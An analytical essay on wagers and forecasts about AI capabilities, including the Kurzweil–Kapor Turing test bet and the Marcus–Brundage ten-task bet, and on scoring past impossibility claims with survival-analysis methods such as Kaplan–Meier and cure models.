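According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kapor bet Kurzweil that "By 2029 no computer – or machine intelligence – will have passed the Turing test", with $20,000 at stake. This wording doesn't specify whether a pass during 2029 would count or what a pass is. The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) settle both by giving the computer until the end of 2029 and having a committee run the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, have one seat each, and a third member takes a position between theirs.

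The committee chooses three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each foil and with the computer, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. All four candidates may lie about themselves. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two foils.

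Even a perfect imitation of a person would often fail the second condition in a single trial. If the judges could see no difference between the candidates and ranked them at random, the computer would meet it only 9 times in 16. Each session has at least three trials, but no rule sets how many of them the computer must pass. Kurzweil may also call for sessions before 2029 if he finds the money, although the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, doesn't have to hold more than two. Since one successful session wins the bet, every extra session improves his chances.

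The best-known recent result comes from an easier test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, the interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time, well below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast. The result shows that a machine can do what Turing predicted, though about 25 years later than he expected.

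It doesn't settle the bet, because the bet's judges have 24 times as long with each candidate and Kapor has a say in choosing those judges. Kurzweil himself declined to claim an easier win in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was reported to have passed a Turing test. He found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

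In October 2025 the bet was still open. Forecasters on Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. If no computer has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins, but that wouldn't show that machines can never pass. It might not even show that the machines of 2029 can't, if the session has only a few trials and the computer is unlucky in the rankings.

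### Five pictures

Alexander's bet was about composition, an image model's ability to put the right objects in the right relation to each other. The models of 2022 often mixed these relations up. One of his five prompts was for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He bet that by June 2025 a model would get at least three of the five scenes right, and a reader called Vitor bet that no model would.

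Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, partly because the pictures had robots where the prompts asked for people, and he withdrew the claim. He could still win the bet, which had more than two years left. In July 2025 he claimed victory again, this time with pictures from GPT-4o.

The requirement that a picture be right "in every particular" made the bet much easier to settle, but people could still disagree about details. To celebrate, Alexander posted a picture that combined elements of several prompts, including a fox in lipstick with a red basketball and a raven. Readers argued about whether the raven sat on a real shoulder and whether the ball was red or orange.

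Marcus objected more broadly that the prompts had been public for three years, and that examples developers can train on are a poor test of general ability. The bet was only about whether a model could draw these scenes, so his objection doesn't affect its outcome. But it does affect the claim that image models now understand composition in general, which the bet can't verify. Some readers tried other prompts and found that GPT-4o handled most combinations of objects well but kept drawing clocks that showed ten past ten. Secret prompts would have made the bet more informative, but the bettors would have had to trust someone to keep them secret.

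### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on a list of tasks that AI would have to do. Other people added to the stake until it reached $500,000, but Musk didn't reply, according to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022). Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet on a longer list in December 2024. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage), Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance.

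The threshold favours Marcus. Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-quality books, write Oscar-quality screenplays and make Nobel-quality discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. A system that failed only these three would score seven, and Brundage would lose.

Another term of the bet favours Brundage. The judges have to decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example with a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, perhaps because it wouldn't be profitable, and the judges would then have to estimate whether such a system would work.

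Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026) that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. He is one of the bettors, and the judges may disagree. The evidence on the individual tasks is uneven.

| Task | Nearest evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel | No agreed result |
| Write short biographies and legal briefs without inventing anything | Marcus says that models still make things up |
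| Learn almost any new video game within hours | GPT-6 Astra mastered the simple games of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Agents have written a browser and a C compiler, with faults |
| Write outstanding books and screenplays | No agreed result; one forecaster's easier test of game writing not met |
| Make a Nobel-quality discovery | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a candidate, but its origin is in dispute |
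| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Models write long Lean proofs, which may differ from the written ones |

On code, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports success on very large software projects whose results are easy to check. The browser and compiler examples come from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which describes them as very well-specified tasks that would take a person weeks or months. It says agents completed them, though "not perfectly". The bet requires code without bugs and allows for a user who can't specify the task as well.

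The evidence on creative writing is thinner. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks predictions about what AI would do by the end of the year. Multiple systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none had passed the test of turning a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an admired existing one.

For the last task, Marcus and Brundage clarified that the AI must successfully convert proofs from all 20 of 20 papers in different areas of mathematics. A system with a 95 per cent chance of converting each paper correctly would have only about a 36 per cent chance of converting them all. Other tasks on the list have similarly high standards, set by the terms "reliably", "bug-free" and "almost any", so Marcus's count could be right even if models can often do several of the tasks. For the same reason, a win for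 Marcus would be weak evidence about whether machines will ever do them.

### New dates for old predictions

When a date passes, the person who made the prediction can choose another. In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus called the second prediction the same as the first with a later date, though the wording differs.

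Forecasters can reasonably change a forecast when the evidence changes, provided they count the old one as a miss. Marcus complains that Musk moved the date quietly and that most journalists let him. Even if AI reaches that level by the end of 2027, as Musk later predicted, his prediction for 2025 will still have been wrong.

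## How to count past claims as held or failed

People often judge a new impossibility claim by how earlier ones turned out. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay on whether language models can reason generally, describes "a recurring pattern" in which people claim that these models can never do something and the next version promptly does it. It concludes that readers should probably be sceptical of such claims by default. This argument relies on an informal tally of which claims held and which failed. A claim counts as failed only after someone demonstrates a model doing what it supposedly couldn't, but the claims counted as held have little in common.

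Five categories separate them:

- **Proved:** a theorem rules the task out for machines that fit its definitions.
- **Expired:** the claim's closing date passed without a demonstration.
- **Untestable:** no demonstration could refute the claim.
- **Open:** a demonstration could refute the claim, but nobody has produced one, and any closing date is still ahead.
- **Refuted:** somebody has produced a demonstration.

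| Claim | Category in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No program can tell, for every program and input, whether it will stop | Proved |
| No program will beat David Levy in a chess match by August 1978 | Expired |
| No machine will write a sonnet out of emotions it has felt | Untestable |
| No machine will ever settle a particular Erdős problem that is still open | Open |
| AI will not do eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
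| No computer will defeat a chess grandmaster before 2000 | Refuted |

A two-column tally of these claims would list five as held and one as failed, although only the first two of the five are known to be true.

An undated claim that rests on observation rather than proof can only stay open or be refuted. As a fixed list of such claims gets older, the share counted as having held can only stay the same or fall, so an early count can make the critics look more accurate than a later one would. Leaving out the open claims also skews the count, because the only settled claims are then the refuted ones and the failure rate is always 100 per cent. Someone who says that every such claim has turned out wrong may just be describing the result of leaving out the open ones.

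### Dreyfus on chess

Before classifying a claim, someone has to decide what its author claimed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his critics disagreed for years about what he had claimed. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus compared Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion by 1967 with the programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote.

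Seymour Papert, co-author of *Perceptrons*, then arranged for Dreyfus to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dreyfus lost badly. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert 1968) recounts that the newsletter *SIGART* printed the game with only Dreyfus's line about amateur chess as comment. Dreyfus protested that this misquoted him, because he had stated a fact rather than made a prediction. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written the line if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

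Dreyfus was right about that sentence. It is in the present tense, in a chapter on the current state of the field, so a later program can't make it false. But in the same report he argued that chess programs faced a limit in principle. To choose a move, a program has to judge positions, for example by working out whether a piece is in danger. That depends on factors such as which pieces defend it, who is ahead, and whether a capture would expose a king to check, and some of these depend on whether other pieces are in danger. He concluded that a program must either cut the definition of danger short and play crudely, or include everything and end up with a circular definition. Dreyfus thought people avoid this by keeping their definitions loose and sharpening them only as far as a decision requires, which he believed a digital computer could not do.

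Dreyfus concluded that significant developments in chess and similar fields would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". His claim covered only digital computers. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like those of a human being. Even in 1965, he wrote that it was unclear how complete a definition of danger would have to be for good or even mediocre chess.

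His report therefore needs several entries in a tally.

| What Dreyfus wrote in 1965 | Machines it covers | Category |
|---|---|---|
| No chess program can play even amateur chess | Programs of 1965 | None, because it concerns only existing programs |
| A program that judges positions in this way will play crudely or not at all | All digital computers | Refuted, by Deep Blue at the latest |
| Significant developments in chess need a different sort of computer | All digital computers | Refuted, on any ordinary meaning of "significant" |
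| The boundary of what computers can do "is near" | All digital computers | Untestable until somebody says where the boundary is |

In 1968 the third entry was harder to classify as held or failed. Greenblatt's program played respectable tournament chess but was nowhere near the world championship. Papert pointed out that Dreyfus would be embarrassed whether or not the program was judged significant. If it was not significant, Dreyfus had denied only that computers would do far better than most people, and much of the optimism he ridiculed was reasonable. If it was significant, his method of finding limits had produced a wrong answer.

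Later coders have also disagreed. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged Dreyfus by his 1965 report and disregarded his later statement that he had never called AI's achievements impossible. They thought the report strongly suggested that progress had a limit, and counted this as his main error. But they found most of his other predictions "astoundingly prescient", including that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. They also credited him with seeing that decent chess computers were far off, which is hard to reconcile with Papert's account of the game Dreyfus lost soon afterwards.

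Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes renewed interest in Dreyfus as a critic whom events have proved right. He has a fair case on ambiguity for the AI of his own time, but chess counts against him, so recording a single result for him would leave out one of the two.

### Six claims about neural networks

The dispute over Apple's puzzles produced another list of past claims. LawrenceC (2025), in *Beware General Claims about ‘Generalizable Reasoning Capabilities’ (of Modern AI Systems)*, called the Apple paper the latest in 60 years of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks and gave six earlier examples "off the top of my head". The categories in the table are not LawrenceC's.

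| Earlier claim | Category |
|---|---|
| A single-layer perceptron cannot represent XOR | Proved |
| Fully connected networks with no specialized parts cannot learn important aspects of language (Gary Marcus, 1990s and 2000s) | Open |
| What neural networks can represent is hard to learn in the worst case (learning theorists, 1990s to mid-2010s) | Proved |
| Language models link words without considering their meaning (the "stochastic parrots" argument) | Untestable, unless somebody names a test of meaning |
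| Transformers, the networks behind current language models, cannot learn about causes from statistical data | Refuted, if correct answers that a model could not have memorized are enough |
| Language models cannot solve certain problems that are simple for people, such as ARC-AGI puzzles | Refuted for ARC-AGI-1, if the claim covered later models |

The third claim depends on the VC dimension, which measures how many data points a family of functions can label in every possible way. When it is high, some patterns take a great many examples to learn. The theorem holds but, like the Ingenia theorem, it doesn't show that real images and text are as hard to learn as the worst case.

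LawrenceC gives the standard replies to several of these claims. The reply to the first two, that modern networks are built differently, is true but refutes neither. Marcus's claim may stay open indefinitely, because few researchers have reason to train a large language model of the kind he described.

By this count, two of the six claims are proved, one is open, one is untestable and two are refuted on some readings. A critic could report four of the six as held. An enthusiast could report six failures, because neural networks went on to do most of what people had taken the claims to rule out. The enthusiast would have a point about what people inferred from the claims, but not about the claims themselves. LawrenceC cites the track record as a reason to prefer careful experiments to grand statements about fundamental limitations. The list supports that preference, but six examples that one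 person remembers are not a fair sample from which to estimate a failure rate.

The last claim in the table also shows why a claim's scope affects whether it counts as held or failed. LawrenceC's version includes the remark that language models cannot multiply ten-digit numbers, which a model with a calculator would refute but a model without one might not.

### Published tallies and their rules

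Armstrong and colleagues reviewed five famous sets of statements about AI. They treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including statements that something is impossible. If an argument has no obvious testable consequences, they look for some in the intuitions behind it, and accept that its author may disagree with the result. For example, they turn Lucas's argument that Gödel's theorem rules out AI into the prediction "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs".

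Searle's Chinese room yields three predictions under this rule:

- Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people design better AI.
- The symbol-manipulating programs of Searle's day will not succeed.
- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

Armstrong and colleagues judged the first two correct and the third too early to call. It is hard to see what could have counted against the first, which was only that progress "may" help. The second was a real prediction, but its success doesn't show that programs cannot understand. A tally should list extracted predictions separately from Searle's original claim, so that an untestable claim isn't credited with two successes.

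Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the world of 2009. Its predictions for that year were split into 172 statements, and nine volunteers judged them in random order, making 531 judgements in all. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, to allow for the book's use of a round ten years.

| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
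| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

Adding the first two rows gives the 42 per cent that Armstrong and colleagues report, which they thought impressive for such specific predictions. Leaving out the judgements that nobody could classify raises the figure to 48 per cent. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself, he scored 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent). The choice of judges and rules can therefore move a score from under half to over 90 per cent, even for predictions whose date has passed. Undated impossibility claims are even harder to score because many are still open.

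### Allowing for claims that are still open

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They know how long each of these patients has survived so far, but not how long the patient will live, so they call the record *censored*. An open claim is censored in the same way, because it has survived so far and its final outcome is unknown.

Suppose a list has ten claims with no deadline. Machines refuted six of them after 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30 years. The other four are still open after 2, 4, 10 and 40 years. If each claim is counted as either held or failed, 40 per cent held. But one of those four has lasted only two years, and all six refuted claims lasted longer than that.

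In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for such data. It uses each claim only for as long as anyone has observed it. For each age at which a claim was refuted, one calculates what fraction of the claims that had lasted that long, and were still under observation, survived. Multiplying the fractions up to a given age gives the share of claims expected to survive beyond that age.

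| Years since the claim | Under observation just before | Fraction that got through | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8/9 | 89% |
| 5 | 7 | 6/7 | 76% |
| 8 | 6 | 5/6 | 63% |
| 12 | 4 | 3/4 | 48% |
| 20 | 3 | 2/3 | 32% |
| 30 | 2 | 1/2 | 16% |

The first row starts with nine claims because the two-year-old claim has already dropped out. The four-year-old claim drops out before the second row, and the ten-year-old claim before the fourth. After 30 years one claim remains, and it is still open at 40. An estimated 16 per cent or so of such claims survive for 40 years, well under half the figure from the two-column tally.

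That 16 per cent rests on a single claim, and would fall to zero if a machine refuted that claim next year. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the 40-year figure runs from about 1 to 50 per cent, so ten claims are too few for a precise estimate.

### Estimating the share that never fails

Surviving 40 years is not the same as surviving for ever. Cancer researchers needed this distinction because some patients are cured and never relapse, while others have not relapsed yet. In 1949 John Boag proposed what statisticians now call a mixture cure model. Applied to claims, it assumes that a share *p* will never be refuted, and that a fraction *S* of the rest are still open after *t* years. The share of all claims still open at that time is

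*p* + (1 − *p*)*S*.

This is also the denominator of the earlier formula for a single challenge, but here the aim is to estimate *p* from the record rather than assume it. As the years pass, *S* falls towards zero and the curve levels off at *p*. Because *p* includes claims about tasks that are possible but that no machine ever does, it is an upper limit on the share of claims that are true.

It is hard to tell when the curve has levelled off. The statisticians Ross Maller and Xian Zhou showed in the 1990s that the last value of the Kaplan–Meier estimate approximates *p* well in a large sample if follow-up is sufficient, which roughly means that the longest period of observation outlasts the slowest case that will eventually fail. The invented list has no refutations in the ten years after its last one, but there was also a ten-year gap between the two refutations before that. A decade without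 a refutation is therefore weak evidence that refutations have stopped.

For real claims about AI, nobody knows how long the slowest solvable challenge will take to solve. Someone who said in 1957 that no computer would ever beat the world chess champion would have looked right for forty years. If solvable challenges have a constant solution rate, there is no limit on how long one can take, so follow-up can only be long enough for nearly all of them to have been solved.

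The record of claims about large language models falls far short of this. It covers about six years, since GPT-3 appeared in 2020. In each of two hypothetical worlds, half of the claims fail at a rate of 0.5 a year. The other half never fail in the first world, but fail at a rate of 0.01 a year in the second.

| Years since the claims | Still open if half never fail | Still open if all eventually fail |
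|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 34% |
| 100 | 50% | 18% |

Consider two hypothetical worlds, one where half of impossibility claims hold forever and one where all of them eventually fail. After six years, the share of claims that have failed would differ between these worlds by about three percentage points. Telling them apart reliably would take more than 2,000 claims, each followed for the full six years. We can't yet tell from any count of recent claims about language models which world is closer to ours.

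The short record also partly explains the pattern in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. These models are only a few years old, so any claim about them that has failed must have failed within a few years. How quickly those claims failed is not evidence about whether the remaining claims will fail.

### Challenges that people abandon

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that a claim which drops out of observation is as hard to refute as one of the same age that stays in. This assumption is reasonable if claims drop out only because the count ended on a particular date. It can be wrong when claims drop out because people stopped working on a challenge.

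Suppose the invented claim that dropped out after ten years did so because researchers stopped working on the task. If they stopped because the task was hopeless, the claim would have survived to 40 years, and the estimate should be 25 per cent instead of 16. If they lost interest because the task had become easy and a machine could have done it in the eleventh year, the estimate should be 13 per cent. Without the assumption, the list shows only that the share of claims surviving 40 years would be between 10 per cent, if the three younger open claims all failed by then, and 40 per cent, if none did. The two-column tally therefore gives the critics the most favourable result the record allows.

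A coder also has to decide when to stop counting an abandoned claim as surviving. If nobody has attempted a task since 1990, listing the claim as open until 2026 adds 36 years of survival in which nobody tested it. Ending the count at the last serious attempt is better, but it makes the result depend more heavily on why people stopped trying.

Recent claims may hold for longer or shorter than old ones did, even if nobody gave up trying to refute them. Machines have already done many of the easier tasks, so people who say "never" today may be choosing harder ones, which would make their claims last longer. But machines in the first two years after a 2024 claim are much stronger than those in the first thirty years after a 1965 claim, which would make the newer claim fail sooner. We can't separate these effects using a list that pools old and new claims by age.

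One partial check is to compare open and settled claims on features that were visible from the start. Armstrong and colleagues did something similar with predictions of human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Over a third of the 95 put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as the rest. That similarity gives no reason to expect the open predictions to do better. For impossibility claims, a similar check could compare how specific the tasks are, whether the author gave an argument that applies to future machines, and how many groups have tried the task.
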